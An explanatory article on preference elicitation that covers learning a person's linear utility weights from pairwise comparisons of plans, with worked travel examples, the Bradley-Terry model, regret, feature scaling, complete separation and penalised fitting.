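# Learning a person's utility weights from pairwise comparisons of plans

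## What is learned from comparing plans

Preference elicitation means working out what a person values by asking them questions, usually so that a computer can choose or plan on their behalf. It draws on economics, operations research and machine learning, and researchers have applied it to product configuration, delivery routing and the driving style of autonomous cars. A routing program, for example, has to weigh driving time, fuel use and how well the driver knows the roads. A single route is unlikely to be best on all three, so the program needs numbers for how much each one matters to the dispatcher.

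We can ask the dispatcher for the utility weights directly, or show the dispatcher two routes, ask which is better, and repeat with new pairs until the answers narrow the weights down far enough.

### Why ask for comparisons

Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) say in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* that people find it hard to specify how several objectives should be balanced, and easier to choose between two finished solutions. This is the usual reason for learning from comparisons. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) add in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* that a robot's users don't care about the weights in its motion planner and judge it by the path it takes. Both claims are premises of engineering papers, and the psychological evidence is more mixed than they suggest.

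Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, had people choose between hypothetical high schools and then state what share of their decisions had depended on each attribute. In the first of four studies, 191 people each made 14 choices among three schools that differed in seven attributes, such as graduation rate. Across the four studies, the average correlation between these stated weights and weights fitted to the choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and the two sets of weights predicted different choices in 16 to 21% of decisions. Some of the mismatch is measurement error, since even simulated respondents who chose exactly by their stated weights had a correlation of only 0.79 in the first study, compared with 0.52 for the human participants.

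*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better agreement. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each with nine attributes, and then reported their weights. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because Morris and colleagues correlated across attributes within each person, while Cash and Oppenheimer correlated across people for each attribute. Around half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving them out lowered the averages only to 0.75 and 0.82.

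So the claim that people have no idea of their own weights is too strong. But in both papers people stated their weights after a run of choices, and neither paper measured what they would have stated before making any, as they would have to on a form with sliders. A hundred choices is also a lot to ask. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, put a realistic number at a few tens of comparisons per person.

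### Features, weights and answers

A *plan* is any course of action that the person can judge as a whole, such as a route, a schedule or an allocation policy. A *feature* is a number describing one aspect of a plan. Suppose a traveller is choosing among four trips, each described by two features, cheapness and speed, on a scale from 0 to 1 where more is better. Trip A is (0.9, 0.2), which means it is cheap but slow. Trip B is (0.4, 0.8), C is (0.6, 0.6) and D is (0.1, 0.9).

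A *weight vector*, w, holds one number per feature, which expresses how much that feature counts for this person. *Linear utility* is the score a plan gets when one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up:

u(plan) = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

With a weight of 0.4 on cheapness and 0.6 on speed, B scores 0.16 + 0.48 = 0.64. C scores 0.60, D 0.58 and A 0.48.

The model assumes that people value plans by a weighted sum, partly for convenience. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) points out that the solvers that search for plans often cannot handle non-linear functions. Morris and colleagues found that a full weighted sum best described only 40% of their participants; the others took shortcuts. Some shortcuts are little problem for the model, since a person who looks only at price has a single non-zero weight. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*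 (2026) tests the assumption more directly. It describes a procedure for stakeholders who cannot write down bounds on their weights, and tries it on 80 evaluators of language-model output, with at most four comparisons each. For 78 of them, some weight vector agreed with every answer. This supports the assumption less than it may seem to, because the procedure used only 180 comparisons in all, little more than two per evaluator, and two answers seldom rule out every weight vector.

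A *query* is a pair of plans shown to the person with the question which is better. The *feature difference*, Δ, is the features of the preferred plan minus those of the rejected one. The traveller answers four queries:

| Answer | Δ (cheapness, speed) |
|---|---|
| B beats A | (−0.5, 0.6) |
| C beats A | (−0.3, 0.4) |
| B beats C | (−0.2, 0.2) |
| B beats D | (0.3, −0.1) |

Under linear utility, Δ is the only part of a comparison that matters. Preferring B to A means that w · Δ, the weighted sum of the differences, is positive, so −0.5w₁ + 0.6w₂ > 0. The traveller gave up 0.5 of cheapness to gain 0.6 of speed, so the weight on speed, w₂, must be more than five sixths of the weight on cheapness, w₁. The last answer sets an upper limit on w₂. D is slightly faster than B but much more expensive, and the traveller refused to give up 0.3 of cheapness for 0.1 of speed, so w₂ must be less than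 three times w₁.

### Ratios and scale

Both of those conclusions are about ratios, because only the ratios between weights can be learned from comparisons. Multiplying all the weights by ten makes every utility ten times as large but doesn't change the sign of the gap between any two plans. In symbols, for any positive number c, (cw) · Δ = c(w · Δ), which is positive exactly when w · Δ is positive. A traveller with weights (0.4, 0.6) and one with weights (4, 6) rank all trips the same way, so if they answer without error, nobody can tell them apart by asking for comparisons.

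Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat this as one case of a wider problem, which is that no amount of preference data can distinguish two scoring functions that induce the same preferences. They consider the ambiguity harmless for a given use if every function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. This holds for a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan for one person, because rescaling never changes which plan comes first. It doesn't hold when the utilities of two people are added up, because the arbitrary scales would then determine whose wishes count for more.

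Comparisons answered without randomness don't reveal the overall scale of the weights, so researchers fix it by convention. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) require non-negative weights that sum to one. For a traveller who weighs only speed and cheapness, this leaves one unknown, since 0.6 on speed implies 0.4 on cheapness. Wilde and colleagues measure the error in a weight vector by its angle to the true one, which doesn't depend on the vector's length. When answers are partly random, they can give some information about the scale. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of preferring a plan is the logistic function of the utility gap, so larger weights make the answers more consistent.

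### The elicitation loop

Most systems share one loop, which Defresne and colleagues set out as a template. The program starts from some initial weights. It shows the person two plans, records which one the person prefers, and updates the weights. Many methods do this by adding a multiple of Δ, so a preference for B over A lowers the weight on cheapness and raises the weight on speed. The program then picks another pair, often using the new weights. After the last round, it passes the weights to a planner, which searches all feasible plans for the one with the highest utility.

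That last step separates planning from ordinary recommendation. A shop can score every item in its catalogue, but a hundred stops have too many possible routes to list, and the best one may be a route the person never saw during the questions. The weights also have to work on problems other than the ones they were learned from. Defresne and colleagues learned weights on 50 sets of stops and planned routes for 10 new ones, assuming that a dispatcher balances time against fuel in the same way every day.

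The parts of this loop were developed decades apart. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in *Biometrika* in 1952. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) introduced coactive learning, in which a system presents one result and learns from any somewhat better result the user gives back, for instance by clicking on links further down a page of search results. *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning* (Teso, Passerini and Viappiani, 2016) then introduced constructive preference elicitation, in which a program assembles new configurations, such as a laptop from compatible parts. Most earlier work had picked from a list. Defresne and colleagues later used the 1952 model in that constructive setting.

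Developers also use pairwise comparisons to fit the reward models that train language models, with people choosing between two responses instead of two plans. They usually maximize the Bradley-Terry likelihood, which Defresne and colleagues apply to plans.

### Predicting answers, recovering weights, choosing well

The number of comparisons needed depends on what the weights are for. The traveller's preference for B over C implies that the ratio of the speed weight to the cheapness weight is above 1, and the preference for B over D implies that it is below 3. B is the best of the four trips for every ratio in that range, so a planner choosing among them can stop asking. But the range is a poor estimate of the weights themselves, and it is too wide to predict whether the traveller would choose A or D, since D is better than A only if the ratio is above 8/7.

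Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can meet the first goal, predicting answers, without meeting the second, recovering weights. Suppose pairs arrive at random and the person never errs. To predict answers on further pairs from the same source, the learner needs a number of comparisons roughly proportional to the number of features and inversely proportional to the allowed error rate. Recovering the weights can be impossible however many comparisons it sees. In their counterexample, one plan in each pair is better on every feature, so the other is a *dominated plan*. Everyone with non-negative weights gives the same answers to such queries, so the learner can predict them perfectly but learns nothing about w from them.

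If the learner can instead construct its own pairs, it can choose each one to split the remaining range of possible weights near the middle, so that every answer rules out a large part of that range. Ge and colleagues show that on the order of m log(√m/ε) error-free comparisons are then enough to learn the weights of m features to within an error of ε.

For a planner, the third goal, choosing a good plan, is usually the one that matters. It is measured by *regret*, the utility a person loses when the learned weights select a plan other than their true best one. Suppose the traveller's true weights are (0.4, 0.6). A learner that estimates (0.3, 0.7) still picks B, so the regret is zero. One that estimates (0.6, 0.4) picks A, and the traveller loses 0.64 − 0.48 = 0.16. Wilde and colleagues saw the same pattern in a driving simulation with 3,000 random weight vectors. The errors in the weights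 were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered at a few values because many different weights led to the same path.

Regret can be bounded without bounding the error in the weights. Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that their algorithm's average regret over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, even though it never observes a utility, provided each piece of feedback captures at least a fixed share of the possible improvement. Accurate weights also limit regret. Flanigan and Si show that if the total error in the weights is at most ε, regret is at most 2ε, though it can be far below this bound. They simulated people with five features who, when torn between two options, flipped a coin, followed their top priority or favoured candidates like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14 to 24% of the maximum possible error, yet the average regret was only 0.5 to 2.6% of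 the typical gap between the best and worst choice. The worst single decisions lost 17 to 39% of the largest gap, so a low average is more reassuring for repeated decisions, such as planning a route every morning, than for a single decision, such as allocating one kidney.

Accepting a good plan instead of seeking the best one also reduces the number of questions needed. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, stop asking once the estimated risk of choosing an option more than 5% worse than the best is small enough. In their simulations, this saved 11 to 36% of the additional comparisons allowed. However, their method also asks users how many times better one option is, which gives more information than a preference alone. Using only preferences from simulated users, Defresne and colleagues needed 20 queries to bring average regret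 below 10% on a routing problem with ten stops and five features, and 50 on a PC configuration problem.

The saving depends on knowing which plans the weights will have to rank. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for choosing queries that ignores differences between weight vectors that would not affect the intended use. The method needs a sample of plans that represents that use. For example, if trip B sells out, the traveller's four answers no longer identify the best trip, which is C if the ratio of the speed weight to the cheapness weight is below 5/3 and D if it is above.

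## Describing plans by features

The traveller's trips came already described by cheapness and speed. In practice, someone has to choose the features before the first query, and a learner can't put weight on anything they left out. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a simulated car. The four hand-coded features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding another car. These were enough for safe driving, but after 100 answers per person, the best trajectories for 14 of the 15 participants were almost identical. The features described good driving in general but not how drivers' tastes differ.

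People also have to notice a feature for their answers to reveal its weight. If two routes look the same on a map but one burns more fuel, the dispatcher's choice between them is not evidence of how much the dispatcher cares about fuel. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models a person teaching a robot arm in this way, so comparing two movements gives no information if they match on every feature the person attends to. The robot therefore names the features whose weights are still uncertain and asks the person to focus on those. In a user study, these explanations significantly improved the learned weights. The learner then has to treat each answer as evidence about the named features only, since it has asked the person to disregard the others.

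### Individual decisions or overall results

In organ allocation, people disagree about what the features should describe. The United States ranks lung patients by a weighted sum of attributes, a scheme called continuous distribution, and is considering the same for hearts. To set the weights, the transplant network asks participants which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, should count for more if all else is equal. Researchers working on kidney exchange have similarly asked which of two patients should come first.

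*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) objects that such questions confuse means with ends. Someone may want urgent patients to come first because they think fewer people would then die waiting. Whether a large weight on urgency does reduce deaths is an empirical question, which a simulator can answer better than a participant can. *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) adds that comparing all of patients' many attributes in pairs would be too much work.

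Zilberstein and colleagues instead asked people to compare results for the whole system. The table shows one such query and the average utility weights of the 26 people who finished.

| Feature | Option A | Option B | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.37 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.28 |
| Transplant within one year | 77.1% | 75.2% | 0.12 |
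| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 62.6% | 57.2% | 0.09 |
| Transplant rate, patients who are biologically hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.10 |
| Miles travelled per donor heart | 854 | 805 | 0.04 |

Participants saw natural units and yearly totals, such as 692 fewer deaths under option B. The program scaled every feature from 0 to 1 and reversed the sign of miles, so that a higher value was always better. The weights can only be interpreted relative to those scales. A weight of 0.04 on miles means that going from the worst value to the best adds little to a plan's utility. If the scale covered twice the distance, the same preference would need twice the weight relative to the others.

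Outcome features give the planner something to optimise. Zilberstein and colleagues trained an allocation policy that reached 95% of the utility attainable with perfect foresight, compared with 66% for the current American policy. But they scored both policies with the utility they had elicited and didn't test a policy built from patient-level answers, so the result doesn't directly compare the two ways of asking. Outcome features can also leave out something a person cares about. A participant who believes that a child should come before an adult, whatever the totals, can't express that when plans are described only by six averages. It is generally better to describe a plan by its outcomes, such as a route's cost and arrival time, than by features such as its share of motorway, unless the person cares about those features for their own sake.

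### A fixed exchange rate

Linear utility assumes that features trade off at the same rate at every level. With weights of 0.4 on cheapness and 0.6 on speed, a 0.3 gain in cheapness is always worth as much as a 0.2 gain in speed, whether the trip is fast or slow.

A utility that is linear in price and arrival time can't represent a hard deadline. Suppose a traveller has a wedding at noon and can choose between three trains. The first arrives at 11:30 and costs €50, the second arrives at 11:50 for €40, and the third arrives at 12:10 for €30. The traveller prefers the second to the first, because it saves €10 and still arrives on time, and prefers the second to the third, which would miss the ceremony. No weights on price and arrival time fit both answers, because each train is €10 cheaper than the one before and arrives twenty minutes later. A linear utility that ranks the second train above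 the first must therefore also rank the third above the second.

The easiest fix is to add a feature that is 1 for trains arriving after noon and 0 otherwise. A large negative weight on this feature explains both answers. The utility has to be linear in the features, but a feature can be any function of the plan. If being late is unacceptable, the planner can instead treat the deadline as a constraint and leave it out of the weights.

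### Why planners keep linear utility

Apart from the limits of solvers, there is a theoretical reason to assume some structure. Suppose we know only that a person's utility is monotone, meaning that improving a feature never makes a plan worse. Proposition 1 of Zilberstein and colleagues concerns two such people, each of whom finds any outcome either acceptable or not, and a procedure that must find the outcome with the highest total utility. If the procedure must succeed with probability at least 2/3 for every such pair, the number of bits it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of features, and a choice between two plans supplies at most one bit.

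Outcomes that are equally good on half the features and score zero on the rest show why. None of these dominates another, so monotonicity gives no information about which ones a person accepts, and the procedure has to search two arbitrary lists for a common entry. With 20 features there are 184,756 such outcomes. With the six features of the heart study there are only 20, so the result is less of a concern there. The result also supports assuming something beyond monotonicity, but linearity is only the simplest choice. The better evidence for linearity in that study is empirical, since none of the language models tested predicted people's choices better than the linear weights did.

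### Richer utilities

An *interaction term* is an extra feature made by multiplying two others, so that the value of one can depend on the level of the other. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of conciseness in a chatbot's responses, where the ideal level is higher for a summary than for creative writing. The utility stays linear in its weights, but six features have 15 pairs, so including every pairwise interaction raises the number of weights from 6 to 21, and the person has to answer more questions to estimate them.

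In *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility*, Wei, Liu and Xu (2026) divide the range of a single quantity, such as arrival time, at breakpoints and learn how much utility changes between each breakpoint and the next. For the wedding guest, utility would change little between 11:30 and 11:50 and a lot between 11:50 and 12:10. These changes act as weights, so methods for linear utilities still apply. However, people must compare lotteries, which is harder than comparing two trains, and the method's guarantees assume answers without error.

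A *Gaussian process* makes a weaker assumption, that plans with similar features have similar utility, without fixing the shape of the utility function. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) tested one on a robot playing mini-golf, with the speed and angle of the shot as features. A linear utility can only rise or fall steadily with each feature, so its best shot is always at the edge of the robot's range, even when the target is in the middle. After 15 answers from each of ten people, the Gaussian process predicted 74% of their test answers and the linear model 62%. People rated the Gaussian process's shots 6.9 out of 9 and the linear model's 3.4. The choice of queries also mattered, since a Gaussian process trained on random pairs predicted only 62%. In simulations where the true utility was linear, the linear model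 learned faster. Gaussian processes also require heavy computation when there are many features.

A neural network can also learn a feature from the answers. Katz and colleagues added one such feature to their four hand-coded ones, which improved predictions for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2 to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the original features already predicted best. This took 70 answers per person for training and 30 more for choosing among the trained networks, well over the few tens that Flanigan and Si consider realistic. Someone still has to choose the network's inputs. The first network received the distance to the other car but not its direction, so it couldn't distinguish driving ahead from driving behind. When the researchers added an input for relative position, the learned feature showed one driver's preference for being in front.

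### Units and scale

Changing a feature's unit doesn't change the plans, but it can change the preferences a learner infers from them. For example, the *perceptron update* adds a multiple of Δ to the weights. Suppose the features are euros saved and hours saved, both weights start at 1, and the multiple is 0.1. If the traveller chooses a train that costs €20 more and arrives an hour earlier, Δ is (−20, 1). The new weights are 1 − 2 = −1 for money and 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 for time. After one answer, the negative weight implies that the traveller prefers to spend more money. If we measure money in hundreds of euros instead, Δ is (−0.2, 1) and the new weights are a sensible 0.98 and 1.1.

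The error is so large because two effects multiply. Changing the unit from hundreds of euros to euros makes the feature's values 100 times larger, so its weight should be 100 times smaller. But the update to that weight also becomes 100 times larger, so the step is 10,000 times larger relative to the correct weight.

Many learners add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so that a few answers can't produce extreme weights. This penalty depends on units as well. A traveller who values an hour at €20 could have weights of 0.05 per euro and 1 per hour, or 5 per hundred euros and 1 per hour. The sum of squares is 1.0025 in the first case and 26 in the second. Switching from euros to hundreds of euros therefore changes the source of almost all the penalty from the time weight to the money weight.

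*Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* compares four ways of handling scale in a perceptron learner. The features count the facts and rules that an explanation uses. One Sudoku explanation uses eight facts and one rule, and another uses four facts and three rules, so they differ by 4 in facts and 2 in rules. Without scaling, a choice between them changes the weight on facts twice as much as the weight on rules. *Local scaling* divides each feature by its larger value in the current pair, which gives differences of 4/8 = 0.5 and 2/3 ≈ 0.67. *Cumulative scaling* divides by the largest value seen in any pair so far. The standard strategy divides by an estimate of the feature's worst possible value in any of the puzzles.

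The researchers tested each option with simulated users who answered 100 queries. The estimated worst-case bounds did poorly, especially on logic-grid puzzles, where the features vary over wider ranges. The bounds were too high, so the scaled features were very small. Leaving the features unscaled also increased regret when the program avoided showing dominated plans. Cumulative and local scaling gave the lowest regret, and local scaling was best on average. This is a little surprising, since under local scaling one extra rule can count for a third in one query and a tenth in the next. Keeping every update at a reasonable size seems to matter more here than keeping the unit fixed, though the experiment covers only two kinds of puzzle.

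### Missing and correlated features

Suppose the traveller hates changing trains and doesn't care about speed, but none of the features records the number of changes. Direct trains tend to be faster, so the traveller keeps choosing fast trips and the learner gives speed a high weight. Its predictions remain good as long as fast trips are direct. But when the planner searches for fast trips, it finds a very fast one with three changes, which the traveller would hate.

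A similar error can occur when both features are present but always vary together. If every preferred plan is better by 0.5 on each of two features, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all give a utility gap of 0.5, so the person's answers can't distinguish between them. A penalty on squared weights selects (0.5, 0.5), because its squares sum to 0.5, while those of the other two sum to 1. If the person cares only about the first feature, this wrongly assigns half the weight to the second.

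Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how correlation between features affects a learned reward model, using language-model responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated preferences from a utility with a quarter of its weight on truthfulness and three quarters on instruction following, and trained reward models on the texts without the ratings. When the correlation between the two qualities in training rose from zero to 0.9, accuracy on new comparisons from the same source fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. Accuracy on comparisons where one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, a drop that testing on ordinary held-out comparisons would have revealed almost none of.

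A planner is likely to find such cases because it searches for extreme plans. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found that optimising a wrongly learned utility tends to lead away from the situations in the training data and towards behaviour that scores well on the learned utility but badly on the true one. Irrelevant features and noisy answers made this worse.

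The most direct remedy is to show pairs that break the correlation, such as a slow direct train and a fast one with changes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) restricts candidate pairs to those that differ in at most two features, so each answer concerns a single trade-off. However, real plans rarely differ in so few features, and no choice of pairs helps with a feature left out of the description.

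### Putting the weights into words

People can sometimes catch a misplaced weight if they can read it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a set of pairs. The model then condenses these reasons into ten to fifteen named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films or "privacy" for moral dilemmas. They locate each dimension in the numerical representation of the options and learn a person's weights on those dimensions alone.

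In experiments with 899 people who each made 20 choices, named dimensions predicted held-out choices better than the same number of arbitrary dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Arbitrary dimensions are a weak baseline, however, and compared with the dimensions along which the options vary most, the named dimensions predicted choices better for dilemmas and about equally well for films.

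Some participants could also correct the model. After each choice, they saw what the choice implied about their preferences on three dimensions, such as that they love action films. Depending on the condition, they could keep or remove each statement, or move it to another level on a five-point scale. The model then moved its weights towards the corrected statements. For dilemmas, keeping or removing statements raised accuracy by 4.5 points and the five-point scale raised it by 2.3. For films, the scale raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while keeping or removing statements made no reliable difference. Corrections helped most when there were few choices to learn from. People preferred the corrected summaries of their taste in every condition, including the one where corrections had not reliably improved the predictions.

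## Fitting weights with the Bradley-Terry model

The traveller's four answers put the ratio of the speed weight to the cheapness weight between 1 and 3, but only if all four were right. People sometimes pick the worse of two plans, especially when the two are close, and one such answer can rule out the true weights. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by giving every answer a probability. It assumes that a person chooses one plan over another with probability

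p = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · Δ))

where w · Δ is the utility of the chosen plan minus that of the rejected one. This is the logistic function of the utility gap. It equals 50% when the plans are equally good, 73% at a gap of 1 and 95% at a gap of 3. If the person chose the worse plan, the gap is negative, and at −1 the probability is 27%.

One argument for this curve is that it follows from a rule about how odds combine. Under the model, the odds of choosing a plan, p/(1 − p), equal exp(w · Δ), so when utility gaps add, the odds multiply. If the traveller prefers C to A with odds of 3 to 1, and B to C with odds of 2 to 1, the odds for B over A must be 6 to 1. In *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) attribute the proof that this rule leads to the model to a 1955 paper. They also note that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had used the model for chess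 in 1928, 24 years before Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

Suppose a person sees each plan's utility with some random error and picks the plan that looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, this also gives the Bradley-Terry model. If they are Gaussian, it gives the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution function in place of the logistic one. Software for *probit regression* fits the Thurstone model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits.

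The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone curves differ mainly at large utility gaps. If we scale the Thurstone model to match Bradley-Terry closely at small gaps, it gives a 72% chance of choosing the better plan at a gap of 1, compared with 73% under Bradley-Terry. At a gap of 5, the chance of choosing the worse plan is 0.2% under Thurstone and 0.7% under Bradley-Terry, so a surprising answer moves the weights further in the Thurstone model.

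### Reliability and relative weights

Under the Bradley-Terry model, travellers with the same ratio between their weights can differ in how reliably they answer, as these probabilities show:

| Weights (cheapness, speed) | B over C | B over D | B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.6) | 51% | 51% | 54% |
| (4, 6) | 60% | 65% | 83% |
| (40, 60) | 98% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |

All three travellers rank the trips in the same order, but the first answers almost at random and the third almost never makes a mistake. The ratio between the weights describes what a person values, and the length of the weight vector describes how reliably they answer.

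It can help to write the relative weights and the reliability separately. For example, the weights (4, 6) are relative weights of (0.4, 0.6), which sum to one, multiplied by a reliability of 10. In *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Guo and Sanner (2010) include this multiplier in the formula and call it α. The answers depend only on the product of α and the weights, so a program has to fix either α or the scale of the weights. Most programs set α to 1 and let the weights grow or shrink.

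A simulation's scale therefore determines how noisy its answers are. Guo and Sanner drew their simulated users' weights from 1 to 100 and set α to 1. When two items differ by only 10 points in utility, such a user picks the worse one about once in 22,000 answers. A learner tested on these users faces little response noise, except when two items are almost equally good.

The length of the weight vector also doesn't measure how strongly a person feels. Someone who cares deeply about a choice but finds it difficult will answer inconsistently and get a shorter vector, which gives them less influence if a planner adds up several people's utilities. A missing feature also shortens the vector, because the model treats choices that depend on that feature as random.

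### The likelihood and its gradient

Suppose that, for given weights, one answer doesn't affect the next. The probability of the whole set of answers is then the product of their individual probabilities. This product is the *likelihood* of the weights, and maximum likelihood estimation chooses the weights that make it as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

ℓ(w) = −Σ log(1 + exp(−w · Δᵢ))

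To find the gradient, write s for w · Δ. The derivative of −log(1 + exp(−s)) with respect to s is exp(−s) / (1 + exp(−s)), which is 1 − p. The derivative of s with respect to the weights is Δ. Multiplying the two and adding up the answers gives

∇ℓ(w) = Σ (1 − pᵢ) Δᵢ

So each answer pulls the weights towards its feature difference, with a strength equal to the probability of the opposite answer under the current weights. An answer with a predicted probability of 99% pulls with a strength of 0.01, and one with a predicted probability of 10% pulls with a strength of 0.9. At the maximum, the pulls cancel out.

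Differentiating again gives the matrix −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ΔᵢΔᵢᵀ. Along any direction v, the second derivative is −Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(v · Δᵢ)², which is never positive. The log-likelihood is therefore *concave*, so it has no lower peaks where an algorithm could get stuck. It can still be flat in some directions, for instance when two features always vary together.

*Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) notes that, with linear utility, fitting the Bradley-Terry model is a logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The inputs are the feature differences. The regression should have no *intercept*, the constant that most software adds by default. Swapping the two plans reverses the sign of Δ and should turn p into 1 − p, which happens only if the constant is zero.

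An intercept is useful if people may favour whichever plan appears on the left. Each row must then contain the left plan's features minus the right plan's, with the outcome recording whether the person chose the left plan. If every row instead contains the chosen plan's features minus the rejected plan's, every outcome is a yes, and the model can fit them all by increasing the intercept without limit.

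The fitting algorithm has six steps:

1. Put the features on comparable scales and compute Δ for each answer.
2. Start from some weights, such as zero.
3. Compute p for each answer under the current weights.
4. Add up (1 − p)Δ over all answers to get the gradient, g.
5. Change the weights. Gradient ascent adds a small multiple of g. Newton's method adds H⁻¹g, where H = Σ p(1 − p)ΔΔᵀ is the curvature with its sign reversed.
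6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until g is close to zero.

For the trip data, every p is 0.5 at the start, so the first gradient is half the sum of the four feature differences, or (−0.35, 0.55). Gradient ascent begins by lowering the weight on cheapness, because the traveller chose the more expensive trip in three of the four queries.

### When one set of weights fits every answer

Without a further restriction, the algorithm never finishes on the four trip answers. The weights (1, 2), whose ratio of 2 agrees with all four answers, give them a combined probability of 12%. The weights (10, 20) raise this to 64%, and (100, 200) to 99.995%. Multiplying the weights by a larger number always makes the answers more probable, so no finite weights are best.

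Statisticians call this *complete separation*. SAS's documentation page *Existence of Maximum Likelihood Estimates* distinguishes three cases. In preference data, there is complete separation if some weight vector ranks every chosen plan strictly above the rejected one. There is quasi-complete separation if no weight vector does this, but some weight vector contradicts no answer and leaves at least one pair tied. There is overlap if every weight vector contradicts some answer, and the likelihood has a unique finite maximum only in this case.

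Separation is normal when there are few answers. For example, an unpenalised fit would have failed for nearly all the evaluators in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. An infinitely long weight vector means that the person never errs, and four answers are far too few to show that.

The usual remedy is to subtract a quadratic penalty from the log-likelihood:

ℓ(w) − (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

The penalty grows with the square of the length of w, while the log-likelihood cannot exceed zero, so exactly one maximum always exists. The algorithm now uses g − λw in place of g and adds λ to each diagonal entry of H. With λ = 0.01, Newton's method goes from zero to (3.15, 6.14) in its first step and reaches the maximum, (3.04, 7.70), by the fourth. The ratio of the second weight to the first is 2.5, so these weights agree with all four answers. Under them, the probability that the person chooses B over A is 96%,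 but the probability of choosing B over D is only 54%.

With λ = 0.1, the maximum is at (−0.57, 2.19). The negative weight implies that the traveller likes paying more, and D is now the best of the four trips, although the traveller chose B over D. So a penalty can lead to weights that contradict one of the traveller's answers even when other weights agree with all the answers.

This happens because a strong penalty keeps the weights near zero, where every p is close to 0.5 and each answer's feature difference counts about equally. The estimate then moves towards a multiple of the unweighted sum of these differences, (−0.7, 1.1), and the single answer in favour of the cheaper trip can't outweigh the other three. Requiring non-negative weights doesn't solve the problem, since the estimate becomes (0, 2.43) and D still comes first. A program can detect the error by checking the fitted weights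 against the answers, and then try a smaller λ.

As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the weights grow without limit, but their ratio approaches 5/3. At that ratio, B beats C and D by the same margin, which is smaller than the margin in any other comparison.

Choosing λ means guessing how large the weights are likely to be. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* explain that the penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on each weight, centred on zero with a variance of 1/λ. The standard deviation is 10 for λ = 0.01 and about 3 for λ = 0.1. With enough answers, one can try several values of λ and keep the one that best predicts held-out comparisons. Four answers are too few for this, so λ has to come from elsewhere, for instance from earlier users. The penalty can also pull the weights towards a better guess than zero, such as equal positive weights.

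### Adding a conflicting answer

Suppose the traveller, who earlier preferred C to A, prefers A to C in a fifth query. The new Δ is (0.3, −0.4). This answer requires a ratio below 3/4, but the earlier preference for B over C requires one above 1, so no weights agree with all five answers. The likelihood now has a finite maximum at (8.92, 9.58), even without a penalty.

| Answers used | λ | Cheapness weight | Speed weight | Chance of B over D | Best trip |
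|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.1 | −0.57 | 2.19 | 40% | D |
| First four | 0.01 | 3.04 | 7.70 | 54% | B |
| All five | none | 8.92 | 9.58 | 85% | B |

The two conflicting answers favour a lower ratio, which brings the utilities of A and C closer together. The estimate is 1.07, just above the limit set by the preference for B over C. The first four answers are consistent with this estimate, and the fifth is an error with a 24% probability under the model.

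The features make this estimate finite. The original Bradley-Terry model gives each item its own score, as chess ratings do. Hamilton and colleagues state that the condition for finite scores is that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in the second group has beaten one in the first. B has never lost, so under that model its score would still be infinite after the fifth answer. With linear utility, B's score depends on the same two weights as the others, and the conflict between A and C limits those weights.

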